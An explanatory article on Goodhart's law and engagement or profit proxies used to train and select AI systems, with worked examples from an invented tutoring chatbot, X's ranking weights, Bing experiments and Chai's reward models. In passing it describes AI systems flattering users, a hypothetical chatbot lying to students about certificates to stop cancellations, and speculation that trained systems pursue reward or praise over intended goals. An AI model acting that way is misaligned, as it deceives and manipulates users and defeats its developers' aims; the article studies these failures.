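# Engagement and Profit as Training Objectives: How They Diverge from What a Company Wants Its AI to Do

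## Proxy objectives and Goodhart's law

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a company uses in place of what it wants an AI system to do. Companies that build recommendation feeds, chatbots and sales assistants usually want things that are hard to measure, such as useful answers or customers who are glad they bought. They can measure how many people open the product, how long they stay, which answers they click to approve and how much they pay. If a company trains a system to raise these numbers, or keeps whichever version scores highest on them, the system may score very well while doing a mediocre job of what the company wanted. AI researchers call this problem Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed similar trouble with monetary targets in the 1970s.

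The *aim* is what the company wants the system to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the aim. The *reward* is the number that training pushes the system to increase. A company can track a proxy for years without training on it; the proxy becomes a reward, or part of one, when the company builds it into training. The *product domain* is the set of situations the product encounters, and of actions it can take, at the time the company chooses the proxy. The evidence for a proxy comes from this domain. A company may see that users who come back also benefit, but it has seen this only in the product with its current features.

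Developers train on proxy objectives mostly because training needs a number. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes training as the gradual adjustment of a model's parameters to improve the value of a mathematical expression, but a goal like "help people learn Spanish" is not such an expression. Even moving a mug across a room is awkward to specify for a robot. Its designer wants the mug moved promptly and nothing broken, and ends up writing a formula that penalises slowness, nearness to other objects and a wrong final position. Rudner and Toner say that specifying the objective gets harder when it is complex, when success takes many steps or a long time, and when the system meets situations its designer did not foresee.

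Teaching a language has all of those features. A proper speaking exam costs money and comes months too late to show which lesson helped. Usage counts avoid these problems because the company's servers record them for every user every day, at almost no cost. Revenue has the further attraction that the company wants some of it for its own sake.

Proxies can still be useful. Rudner and Toner point out that machine learning has made much of its progress on tasks where a good-enough proxy was easy to find. For example, predicting the next word proved a powerful though imperfect stand-in for giving a sensible response.

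### One reward, three companies

Take an invented company that sells a language-tutoring chatbot. It wants its students to learn, and it wants to earn money lawfully. It rewards the chatbot for two things it can count: its userbase, meaning the number of people who use the product in a given period (here, each day), and its net profit. In symbols,

R = a × userbase + b × net profit,

where *a* and *b* are weights that the company picks. Learning does not appear in the formula. Neither does the law, except through whatever fines and refunds eventually reduce the profit.

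Suppose two more invented companies sell the same kind of chatbot as the first, the teaching company, and use the same formula with the same weights. The screen-time company wants only time in the app and does not care whether anyone learns. The profit-only company wants profit by any means, including unlawful ones. Nobody could tell from the reward alone which company was which, so inferring an aim from a reward is a problem in its own right.

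The difference shows up when something happens that the formula leaves out. Suppose the chatbot drifts towards easy lessons in all three products, because students who never fail an exercise keep coming back and keep paying. After a year, they have long streaks of daily practice but cannot order a meal in the language they are studying. The system has failed for the teaching company, but the screen-time and profit-only companies have what they wanted. Or suppose the chatbot starts falsely telling students that they will lose their course certificates if they cancel. The profit-only company would be content with this as long as it was profitable, while the teaching company would consider it a serious fault even when profits were at a record high. In each case, the behaviour and the reward are the same across the three products, and whether the system has malfunctioned depends on the company's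 aim, which is not part of the training.

### Where the law came from

Goodhart coined his law as a joke about monetary policy while he was an adviser at the Bank of England. *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997), a memoir of his career, describes the events behind it. Around 1970 he helped estimate how much money people in Britain hold at given levels of income and interest rates, and the relationship looked quite stable. The Bank used this result as one argument for abolishing its direct limits on lending, because it could steer the money supply through interest rates if the relationship held. It abolished the limits in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years of his estimate.

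The same relationship remained stable for narrow money, which the Bank had not made its main gauge. Goodhart saw a similar pattern abroad. Most of these equations became less reliable in the early 1970s, but the one that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure that a country's central bank had chosen as its indicator.

Goodhart put the observation into a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, lists that paper as the first reference to the law. The usual wording is that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". In the memoir, Goodhart calls this a "jocular footnote" and quotes it from memory without the words "tend to". The version with those words is safer, because his evidence came from a handful of countries over a few turbulent years,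 and critics blamed the British case on loose monetary policy instead.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose 1997 article *‘Improving ratings’* was about the spread of audits in British universities. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law* quotes her sentence in connection with exam results: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her version is shorter and catchier than Goodhart's, but less exact. It leaves out how strongly people optimize for the measure, and it implies that a measure fails as soon as someone adopts it as a target, when a proxy can remain useful under a good deal of mild pressure.

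### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Neither sentence explains why the link breaks. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. Each state *s* of a system has a value G(s) on the true goal, here called the aim, and a value M(s) on the proxy. The decision-maker cannot see G, so it keeps only the states in which M is at or above some threshold. The mechanisms differ in how this selection affects G, and they often operate together.

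*Regressional* Goodhart is what happens when the proxy equals the goal plus noise: M = G + noise. Selecting for a high M selects for a high G and also for lucky noise. Say the teaching company tries two hundred lesson plans on small groups of students and keeps the plan with the best retention, meaning the share of users who come back after a given time. Some of the winner's lead reflects better teaching. Some of it is there because that group happened to contain more people with a trip to Spain already booked. If G and the noise are independent and both follow bell curves around zero, the expected value of the goal, given a proxy score of *m*, is

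E[G | M = m] = m × σ²(G) / (σ²(G) + σ²(noise)),

where σ² is the variance, a measure of spread. With equal variances, a plan that scores ten points above average on the proxy will on average be five points above average on learning.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of measure avoids this effect unless the measure is exact. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, treats it as the easiest of the four effects to overcome, because the company can use Bayes' rule (the formula above is an instance) to work out how far to discount the score. Both claims can be right, because the discount corrects the company's expectations without changing which plan ranks first. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this effect does not feel like what the original law was about. The objection seems fair, because the company has been too optimistic but the underlying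 relation between retention and learning has not collapsed.

The comforting result depends on the noise being well behaved. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends heavily on the tails of the discrepancy between goal and measure, that is, on how common very large errors are. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it does harm. The strong form is more likely when the discrepancy has long tails.

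*Extremal* Goodhart can occur when optimisation pushes a proxy beyond the range of the company's data. Suppose students in the tutoring app practise for between ten and forty minutes a day, and within this range more minutes go with more learning. The company rewards minutes, and the chatbot finds ways to get some students up to four hours. The company may have fitted a straight line to a curve, because the benefit of extra practice was already flattening below forty minutes, but too gently to notice. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. Their other case is a change in regime, where a different process takes over beyond some point. Students who spend four hours a day with a tutor may not be studying much; they may be lonely and chatting in their own language. Fitting a better curve to the old data would not have revealed this, because no student in those data behaved that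 way. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as especially alarming because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

With *causal* Goodhart, the company changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Students who are making progress tend to open the app again the next day because they can feel it working, so return visits are a decent sign of learning. If the company then adds a prize draw for anyone who logs in seven days running, return visits jump but learning stays the same. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant's original 2017 post, distinguishes this variant from the others by whether it disappears when you only choose among existing options. The company would therefore avoid it by choosing the existing lesson plan with the best return rate instead of paying people to return.

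In the same post, Garrabrant said he could not think of a good AI example, since most AI did not act in the kind of environment where the problem arises. This is now out of date, because a chatbot that writes its own reminders and special offers intervenes on its own proxy every day. The damage may be small, though. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains pupils in general exam technique. Pupils' scores on one exam then become a weaker guide to their scores on another, but the pupils may be no worse off.

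*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. The teaching company pays bloggers for each new student who stays active for a week, and some bloggers open accounts themselves and have a script do the exercises. These accounts enlarge the userbase without adding any learners. Manheim and Garrabrant call such cases "cobra effects", after a "supposed" incident in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Those who set the target may also have reasons not to look closely, as when a manager's bonus depends on the userbase. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account in Goodhart's voice published without a byline on a central-banking blog, remarks that authorities often want to show they have met their targets and may overlook manipulation in order to claim success.

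*Goodhart Taxonomy* names this as the main mechanism behind the original law, but Goodhart's own account fits only loosely. He thought that once the lending limits had gone, banks competed hard for market share and offered such good rates on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money again. The banks and borrowers had different goals from the central bank, which is enough to meet Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, but none of them needed to know or care which measure of money the Bank of England was watching. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use as a category, and the 1970s example supports this. The category includes both the blogger with the script and the bank competing for deposits, but a fraud check would stop only the blogger.

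All four mechanisms can operate in a single consumer product that tests many versions, pushes usage beyond its past range, sends its own prompts and pays outsiders for growth. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) makes the related point that the online environment and current business practices make these failures worse.

### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

Goodhart's law concerns the difference between an aim and a measure of it. People who say that an AI product "optimises for the wrong thing" may be referring to this difference or to one of two other problems.

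The tutoring formula illustrates the gap between *aim and reward*, since the teaching company wants learning but rewards something else. Rudner and Toner call the aim the ideal specification and the reward the design specification. Their clearest real example is a tool that Amazon developed to rate job applicants. The company wanted to find strong candidates, and its engineers trained the tool on the résumés of people Amazon had hired before. The tool marked down résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". It is unclear how much Amazon used the ratings, but it had nothing to gain from them. In a more recent example of a company getting behaviour it did not want, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after the chatbot had become excessively flattering. What follows is mainly about the gap between aim and reward.

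Even if a company wrote a perfect reward, the trained system might acquire a different goal, because training changes a system so that it scores better, and several goals could produce the same scores. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, considers several possibilities for an imagined future system. It might adopt the goals its developers wrote down, the goals they meant, or a distorted version of either. It might pursue the reward itself, since, the argument goes, training would correct any other goal whenever it lowered the score. Or it might pursue things that merely went along with reward during training. For example, a tutoring chatbot rewarded for renewals could come to seek praise because students who praised it also tended to renew. It might then keep seeking praise from students who would rather be corrected, and so fail even by the measure it was trained on. Kokotajlo says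 he and his colleagues are extremely uncertain about which outcome to expect.

There is also a gap between *the company's aim and the interests of its users or the public*. Rudner and Toner observe that a system with a well-specified objective can still do harm if its designer is malicious or indifferent. The screen-time company is indifferent, so it sees no problem when its chatbot wastes people's evenings.

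It can be hard to tell which of these gaps a real case belongs to. Rudner and Toner discuss the recommendation systems of companies such as Facebook and YouTube, which train on measures of engagement such as clicks and time spent. These systems appear to learn to show disinformation or extremist material to the users who find it engaging. Rudner and Toner count this as a divergence between aim and reward, since the companies would "presumably" prefer engagement without radicalisation. The classification depends on that assumption. If a company does prefer that, it has a measurement problem and its own reasons to fix it. If it would rather have the extra hours of viewing, it has no measurement problem, but its interests conflict with those of the people it affects. A perfect proxy for the company's aim would not resolve that conflict, and could even make things worse for users. If the screen-time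 company had a more accurate measure of attention, its chatbot would get better at holding the attention of students who are learning nothing.

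## How a company's aim becomes a training signal

The teaching company wants its students to learn a language, but its training software needs a score for every reply the chatbot gives. Companies get from the aim to the score in steps, each time replacing one quantity with another that they can measure sooner or more often. Each replacement leaves something out. A typical chain runs from the aim to long-run profit, then to the userbase, retention, behaviour within a session, single clicks or ratings, a reward model that predicts those clicks or ratings, and finally the trained system. A company may skip a step or never write the chain down.

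### From learning to a click

Profit comes early in the chain because it gives a company one unit for comparing its options. A manager can't easily compare a better grammar course with a cheaper server, but can compare how each would affect profit over the next five years. Students who learn nothing should eventually leave and warn their friends, so profit reflects part of the company's aim. But it leaves out any benefit that never affects the accounts. A student who becomes fluent in eight months and cancels has been taught well, but brings in less money than one who learns slowly for three years.

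A company must wait five years to learn its five-year profit, but it can count its users every day. However, this count treats all users alike, whatever they pay or cost the company, and a big advertising campaign can raise it as easily as better lessons can. Measuring retention removes much of the advertising effect. If the company follows a fixed group of new students and counts how many still use the app on day 30, it learns more about the product itself.

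A company can also use retention to compare two versions of a product in an A/B test, which gives each version to a randomly chosen group of users. It can't use the number of users in each group, because its own random split determines that number. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a Microsoft paper about puzzling test results, excluded users per month from their test metrics for this reason. But retention is slow to measure. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, point out that a 30-day figure takes at least 30 days, during which the same people must keep the same chatbot.

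Session behaviour, such as the number of messages a student sends, is available the same evening but is more ambiguous. People who search more times per session may be having trouble finding something, as Kohavi and colleagues note, and people who search fewer times may have given up. A session total also doesn't show which of forty replies was the good one.

A click or a rating can serve as a training signal because it belongs to a single output, and a large product collects millions of them. But it doesn't show the company why the user reacted. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 users of the social network X. The researchers asked users about their personal values, then compared posts from accounts the users had chosen to follow with posts in their algorithmic feeds. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted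 with a user's values, which the researchers attributed to people engaging more with things they disagree with. Explicit ratings can also do little to separate a good reply from an adequate one. Chai Research, the chatbot company that Irvine and colleagues studied, asks for a rating on 5% of replies, and about 84% of the ratings it received were the maximum of four stars.

Even millions of clicks cover only replies that users have already seen, and during training the system produces new ones with no user there to react. The company therefore trains a reward model on the recorded reactions and uses its predictions as the reward. The reward model can score any reply within moments, but its predictions are learned from an older system's replies and may be wrong for unfamiliar kinds of reply. Training then adjusts the system to increase this predicted reward, which is now six replacements removed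 from the student's Spanish.

How much the choice of measure matters depends partly on how capable the system is. Harry Shum, who ran research and development at Microsoft's search engine Bing, wrote in his introduction to Craswell and Radlinski's *Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing* that no perfect measure of user satisfaction exists. He added that the choice of a substitute strongly influences the search results once the machine-learning systems are "powerful enough".

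### Why quarterly profit cannot score a single reply

Total profit doesn't work as a direct reward for a chatbot because it doesn't distinguish one reply from another. Reinforcement learning, the family of methods that adjusts a system according to a reward, roughly makes outputs more likely if they scored above average and less likely if they scored below. Suppose the chatbot sends 90 million replies in a quarter, and the company then reports a profit of $4 million. If every reply receives the same score based on that profit, none is above or below average, so training has no basis for favoring any reply over another.

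Comparing quarterly profits would give the company four numbers a year, and exchange rates, wages and competitors' price cuts would affect all of them. The company may also have replaced the chatbot before the accounts are ready.

Profit per student is a finer measure, but it is still too coarse to judge individual replies. A student pays one monthly fee for several hundred replies, and the fee is the same whether any one reply was brilliant or wrong. Working out which action deserves credit for a later result is called the credit assignment problem. Clicks make this problem much easier, which is a large part of their appeal. The problem is also easier for a sales assistant, because a purchase may follow within minutes of the reply that prompted it.

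### Many predicted actions, one score

A recommendation feed can draw on many kinds of click at once. The usual method is to predict how likely a viewer is to take each of several actions on a post, multiply each probability by a weight, and add up the results:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + … + wₙ × P(action n).

X published the code for its recommendation algorithm, including the weights, on 13 August 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reports that X held back the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, counts about sixty predictions for each post. In that release, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and copying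 the post's link 20. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* gives negative weights for marking a post "not interested" (−43) and reporting it (−234).

This example scores two invented posts for one viewer. The first explains when to use each of the Spanish past tenses. The second claims that anyone who needs a language app is too stupid to travel. The scores below use invented probabilities, X's August weights and only four of the sixty actions.

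| Predicted action | Weight | Explanation: probability | Explanation: points | Insult: probability | Insult: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 0.025 | 6% | 0.300 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.3% | 0.060 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| "Not interested" | −43 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.4% | −0.172 |
| **Score** | | | **0.092** | | **0.188** |

The insult scores about twice as high, even though the viewer is less likely to like it and four times as likely to dismiss it. Nearly all of its points come from replies, and its advantage comes from the weight that people at X chose to give them. The prediction model is trained only to forecast what viewers do, and X could use the same forecasts to rank posts in a completely different order.

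These weights multiply predictions for one viewer, so they are not exchange rates between actions that have already happened. Someone divided 234 by 0.5, and the claim spread that one report cancels out 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that this is wrong because the formula contains no count of likes or reports, and a rare action needs a large weight for its tiny probability to affect the score. X also adjusts the sum afterwards, for example by multiplying it by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the author. If the insult came from a stranger and the explanation from someone the viewer follows, the insult would still score higher, 0.141 to 0.092.

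Platforms change such weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted about the formula that Twitter (now X) published in 2023. The newest values come from Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, another AI-assisted reading by a commentator. By about the start of December 2026, the weight on likes was 0.708, and the weight on "not interested" had moved in four steps from −43.2 to −55.72. If the other two weights in the table stayed the same, the explanation would now score 0.100 and the insult 0.145.

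Mick also found labels for posts that push people to reply. According to X's description, predicted replies do not count towards the ranking of a post labelled this way. Under this rule, the insult would lose 0.30 points, putting its score well below zero. Mick could not confirm that the rule was live, because one switch is missing from the public code. Still, X would have little need for the rule if predicted replies reliably identified posts it wanted in the feed.

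### Choosing among trained versions

A metric can shape a system without being its reward. Suppose the teaching company trains ten versions of its chatbot with slightly different rewards, gives each to a random group of students, and releases the one with the best 30-day retention. If the company does this every month for three years, its chatbot will have become very good at bringing people back, even though no version was rewarded for retention. Companies can also use separate metrics for training and testing, as OpenAI has done with approval clicks in training and usage figures in tests.

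This selection can be strict. Kohavi and colleagues cite an earlier Microsoft finding that only a third of the ideas tested at the company improved the metric they were meant to improve. In 2013, Bing called controlled experiments its main way of separating good ideas from bad ones. An A/B test gives far less information than training does, because it reduces weeks of use by thousands of people to a few comparisons. It can also select only among versions already built. But it can use slow or coarse measures, such as retention and revenue per user, that can't be used to score a single reply.

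The best-known warning about such tests comes from Bing, where a bug in one experiment gave some users very poor search results. In that group, distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Kohavi and colleagues explain that people had to search again to find what they wanted, and that they clicked on more advertisements because the ads looked more relevant beside bad results. These gains were close to what Bing's management wanted, since its top long-term goals included a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. A team that launched every change that raised queries and revenue per user would have launched the bug.

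To find a better metric, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

The random split fixes the number of users during a test. Sessions per user should go up, on the view that satisfied people come back more often. Queries per session should go down, as long as people still finish what they came to do. A rise in total queries can therefore be good or bad, depending on whether it comes from more sessions per user or more queries per session. The paper recommends customer lifetime value as the guiding principle. Long-term measures of this kind are among the remedies that companies have tried.

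Their short account of the bug gives neither the number of users nor the length of the test. The claim that people would eventually have left for a competitor is an inference, though a reasonable one for a search engine, since users can easily switch. If a company's customers cannot easily leave, its profits might not suffer for a long time.

Another Bing test shows how a company can use two metrics together. The team wanted to add extra links to advertisements, but only if average revenue per user rose without harming the main measures of user engagement. A measure that must not get worse for a change to launch is called a guardrail metric. The links raised revenue but made the engagement measures worse, probably because they took up space on the page. When the team then reduced the average number of advertisements per query, the links still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year,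 and the effect on users was neutral.

### Longer chats and returning users at Chai

Chai Research runs an app in which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine and colleagues assume that the purpose of such a chatbot is to be engaging and entertaining, so little changes in the first step, from aim to proxy. Their 2023 experiments are informative about the later steps, where the company has to decide which kind of engagement to predict.

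The chatbot was GPT-J, an openly available language model with six billion parameters, which the researchers had tuned on novels and other literature. They trained much smaller language models as reward models, using up to 24 million logged replies. A reward model might use the text of a conversation to predict whether the user would keep chatting, or whether they would press the button that asks for a different reply. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score. The reward model affected only which draft the app sent, because the researchers did not train the chatbot itself on engagement.

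In a 30-day A/B test, three groups of new users each got a chatbot with a different reward model, and a fourth group got one with no reward model. The table shows the changes relative to the fourth group.

| What the reward model predicts | Average chat length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
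| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

The reward model that lengthened chats the most did the least for retention. This may be because people stay to correct or argue with a reply they dislike, and remember the annoyance the next day, but the experiment did not test this. The difference in retention between the first two rows is roughly twice its margin of error, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

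Chai's usual procedure would have made this pattern hard to find. The researchers normally compared chat length over about twelve hours, and ran the 30-day retention test only on reward models that beat the previous best. A reward model that lengthened chats by 3.6% would have been very unlikely to reach the retention test, although it raised retention twice as much as the one that lengthened chats by 23.6%. Screening models with a fast proxy does a lot of damage because the company never sees the long-term results of the versions it rejects.

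The study is a company preprint that still contains placeholders where some numbers should be, and GPT-J is far weaker than the models companies use now. It reports only relative changes in retention, not how many people stayed. No one asked whether users were glad they had spent the time.

### When more use means less profit

Every reply costs the company money to produce, so pursuing profit can conflict with pursuing both retention and longer chats. Irvine and colleagues found that choosing among sixteen drafts instead of four lengthened chats by a further 13.6%. But the cost of running a conversation is proportional to the number of drafts, so sixteen would have cost four times as much. An added delay of one second also shortened chats by about 3%. The researchers stayed with four drafts as a compromise.

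A flat subscription makes the conflict sharper. Suppose the tutoring chatbot costs a student $20 a month, and every 100 messages cost the company $1. The company keeps $15 from a student who sends 500 messages, breaks even on one who sends 2,000, and loses $5 on one who sends 2,500.

Heavier use might still be profitable if it made students stay subscribed longer. If a student renews each month with probability *r*, the expected length of the subscription is 1/(1 − *r*) months. In the invented figures below, students who use the chatbot more are also more likely to renew.

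| Messages per month | Profit per month | Chance of renewing | Expected months | Expected total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $19 | 70% | 3.3 | $63 |
| 500 | $15 | 80% | 5 | $75 |
| 1,000 | $10 | 85% | 6.7 | $67 |
| 2,500 | −$5 | 95% | 20 | −$100 |

Up to 500 messages, usage, retention and profit rise together, and the company could use any of them as a stand-in for the others. Beyond that, usage and retention keep rising while total profit falls, and the most loyal students lose the company the most money. This conflict depends on how the company makes money. If it showed advertisements worth $2 per 100 messages instead of collecting a fee, every additional 100 messages would add a dollar of profit.

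The three tutoring companies reward their chatbots for a mix of daily userbase and net profit. A student who sends one message counts towards that day's userbase as much as one who sends eighty. Because the fee is flat, the chatbot can score well on both measures with students who open the app every day, send one message and leave. Thirty messages a month cost the company 30 cents, leaving it $19.70 from a student who is active every day but gets almost no practice.

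## What a reward reveals about the company's aim

An outsider can't tell the three tutoring companies apart by their shared reward formula, but the formula is still some evidence of what they want. A company that rewards its chatbot for daily users presumably expects daily use to lead to something good, at least in the product as it was when someone picked the weights. How much more an outsider can infer depends on what else the company could have rewarded and what it does when its measures conflict with its aim.

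### Reading a reward in its setting

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for inferring the aim behind a reward. In its example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to encounter grass and dirt paths, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward contains no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes the reward literally may drive into it.

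The researchers propose that the robot treat the reward as evidence of what Alice wants, and interpret it in the setting for which she designed it. On maps with only grass and dirt, a reward with a huge lava penalty and a reward with none produce the same driving. Alice had no reason to prefer one to the other, so the missing penalty is not evidence that she is indifferent to lava.

Suppose the company chose the tutoring reward when the chatbot could only correct exercises and send reminders, and when most students who came back every day also practised every day. The reward contains no penalty for lying to students about their course certificates. This is weak evidence that the company would approve of such lies, because the chatbot couldn't tell students anything about their certificates when the company chose the reward.

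### The likelihood formula

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she values in the setting she has in mind. In symbols,

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w* · φ(ξ)]),

where the average E runs over the routes ξ that the robot would take with probability π(ξ | w̃, M̃). The symbols have these meanings:

- w* is the list of true weights, which describe how much the designer really cares about each feature of the robot's behaviour.
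- w̃ is the list of weights in the reward she wrote.
- M̃ is the training environment, meaning the situations, actions and consequences she had in mind.
- ξ is one complete run of the robot from start to finish.
- φ(ξ) counts the features of that run, such as the number of grass squares the robot crossed.
- w* · φ(ξ) multiplies each count by its true weight and adds up the results, which gives the run's value to the designer.
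- π(ξ | w̃, M̃) is the probability that the robot takes run ξ when it follows the written reward. The model assumes that the robot mostly, but not always, picks high-scoring runs.
- β describes how good the designer is at writing rewards. At β = 0 she writes them at random and the reward carries no information. At a high β she nearly always writes one of the best available.
- ∝ means "is proportional to".

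Bayes' rule turns this around. The probability that some list of weights *w* is the true one, after seeing the reward, is

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · φ̃) / Z̃(w).

P(w) is the prior, the probability the observer assigned to *w* beforehand, and φ̃ is the average feature count the written reward produces in the training environment. Z̃(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written.

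In the lava example, Alice's maps contain no lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero. Whether the true lava weight is −10 or 0, the formula multiplies it by zero. Both candidates therefore get the same likelihood, and seeing the reward doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava.

Dividing by Z̃(w) makes the inference depend on the other rewards Alice could have chosen. If she would be equally happy with every possible run, every reward serves her equally well, and the robot learns nothing from her choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to ordinary conversation. People who hear that some of the apples are red usually conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

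How much a reward reveals about a company's aim depends on what else the company could have measured. If a tutoring company with no affordable test of learning rewards its AI for userbase and profit, that choice reveals very little, because a company that cares about learning would have had nothing better to choose. The same reward is much more suspicious if the company already gives every student a short speaking test each month and leaves the results out of the reward.

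### What happened in Lavaland

The researchers tested their method in Lavaland, a simulation in which a robot moves across a grid one square at a time. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also had lava on 5% of their squares. One robot took the written reward literally. The other used the formula to draw a sample of possible true rewards, then chose its route by assuming the worst of them at every step. The researchers counted how often each robot ran into lava.

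In the easiest version, the robot had a separate label for each type of terrain, including lava. The cautious robot avoided the lava, but the literal one often didn't. In another version, the robot had two sensors whose readings matched for every square on the training maps, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A literal robot could go to the lava because one sensor read it as the target. The cautious robot inferred that a reward based on either sensor would have worked equally well in training, so it headed for squares that both sensors read as the target. A company is in a similar position if its clicks and satisfaction scores have always risen together and it then finds a feature that raises only the clicks.

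In the harder versions, the robot received fifty numbers for each square instead of a lava label. When the researchers fitted the reward directly to those numbers, using a thousand samples of grass, dirt and target, the cautious robot did about as well as before. When they first sorted every square into one of the three known types, all the methods did much worse, partly because the sorting step sometimes labelled lava as target. Product metrics can fail in this way too. A dashboard that counts someone as a "daily active user" doesn't show whether that person was studying or was lonely at two in the morning.

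This small simulation doesn't show that anyone can recover a real company's aim. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their cautious robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as readily as bad ones, and they expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key. They also assume a simple pattern of errors and leave systematic mistakes to later work, but companies make a systematic mistake when they leave out of the reward whatever their servers can't record. Unlike Alice, who has no reason to mislead her robot, a company's spokesperson may have several reasons to give a flattering answer.

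### Three aims and one withdrawn feature

The same reasoning works with three candidate aims for the tutoring company. Before looking at the reward, an outsider thinks there is a 60% chance the company wants its students to learn, a 30% chance it wants them to spend time in the app, and a 10% chance it wants profit by any means. These figures and the likelihoods below are invented.

The outsider then sees the reward. If companies with each of the three aims would be equally likely to write it, say with probability 0.5, then multiplying the outsider's starting probabilities by 0.5 gives 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Dividing each by their total, 0.50, gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 again, so seeing the reward has not changed the outsider's estimate of the company's aim.

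The outsider then sees the company withdraw a feature that counted a ten-second exercise as a full day's practice, after return visits went up and learning went down. The outsider thinks a company that wants learning would withdraw it with probability 0.8, and a company with either of the other aims would do so with probability 0.1. Multiplying these by the outsider's prior probabilities gives 0.48, 0.03 and 0.01, which total 0.52. The outsider should now be about 92% confident that the company wants learning.

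But a company that wants only profit might also withdraw the feature if it feared bad reviews. If the outsider raises that likelihood from 0.1 to 0.6, the third product becomes 0.06 and the total becomes 0.57.

| Aim | Prior | After seeing the reward | After the withdrawal | After the withdrawal, if a profit-seeker would fear for its reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
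| Time in the app | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Profit by any means | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

In the last column, the withdrawal is still good evidence against the screen-time aim, but the profit-seeking aim is slightly more likely than it was at the start. The change in the odds between two aims depends on the ratio of their likelihoods. The odds favoring learning over profit began at six to one. The withdrawal multiplies those odds by eight if a profit-seeking company would rarely make it, but by only 1.33 if such a company usually would.

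A decision can therefore separate two aims only if the aims call for different decisions, and a company has to give something up when it follows one of them. A company gives up almost nothing by issuing a press release saying that it loves learning. If the likelihoods of the press release under the three aims are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.95, the probability that the company wants learning rises only from 0.60 to 0.61. Keeping the harmful feature would be more informative. If the likelihoods of keeping it are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, that probability falls from 0.60 to 0.25.

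The company also has to know about the conflict. A company that never measured learning would see only that the feature was successful, so it would keep the feature even if it wanted students to learn.

### Facebook's test of posts that were "bad for the world"

Facebook faced roughly this kind of choice in 2020. According to a New York Times report that November, the company had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. It trained a model to predict which posts people would call bad, then tested a feed that ranked those posts lower. The test feed showed fewer of them, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker demotion, which left more of the disliked posts in place but did not reduce visits, and Facebook approved that version.

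Facebook's rejection of the stronger demotion is the better evidence of its aim. The company had measured both visits and users' opinion of the posts, so it knew the two conflicted, and it was unwilling to accept fewer visits. Its approval of the milder version is weaker evidence, since a company interested only in engagement could approve that change for the sake of its reputation and lose nothing. The number of visits worked as a guardrail metric, and users' opinion of the posts counted only while visits stayed at an acceptable level.

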